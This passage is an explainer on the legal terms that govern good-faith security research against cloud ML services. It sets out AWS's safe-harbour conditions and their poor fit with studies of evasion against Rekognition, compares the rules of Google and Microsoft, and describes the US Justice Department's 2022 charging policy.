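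AWS offers researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or report them for research done in good faith. If someone else sues them, AWS promises to make it known that the research was in good faith. Its disclosure policy overrides any other AWS terms that conflict with it. In return, researchers must use only their own accounts or get permission, stop as soon as they encounter another person's data, and report a potential flaw within 72 hours of identifying it.

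Those conditions suit someone who has found a broken permission check, but they are awkward for a study of evasion. The promise covers testing for a "security flaw", and AWS has not specified whether a wrong label counts as one, so the argument over terminology could affect whether a researcher is protected. A study that takes months would have to be reported long before it was finished. AWS also asks researchers not to publish until it has addressed the problem, although elsewhere it asks only for a reasonable amount of time. The first request is hard to apply to a weakness that nobody can fully fix.

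The safe harbour does not cover tests on the systems of AWS's customers. AWS can't authorise those tests, and it keeps the right to act against research that targets its customers. Someone who uploaded altered pictures to a real marketplace to see whether Rekognition stopped them would need the marketplace's permission. This may be one reason why researchers usually test the provider's interface rather than customers' websites, even though wrong labels cause harm on those websites.

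In its cloud rules, Google similarly tells researchers to target only their own accounts and discourages tools that generate very large amounts of traffic. The rules require testing to be lawful but contain no promise like AWS's. Microsoft requires anyone testing its systems to follow separate rules for penetration testing.

A company's promises to researchers do not bind prosecutors. Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. This reduces the risk of prosecution, but a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts.
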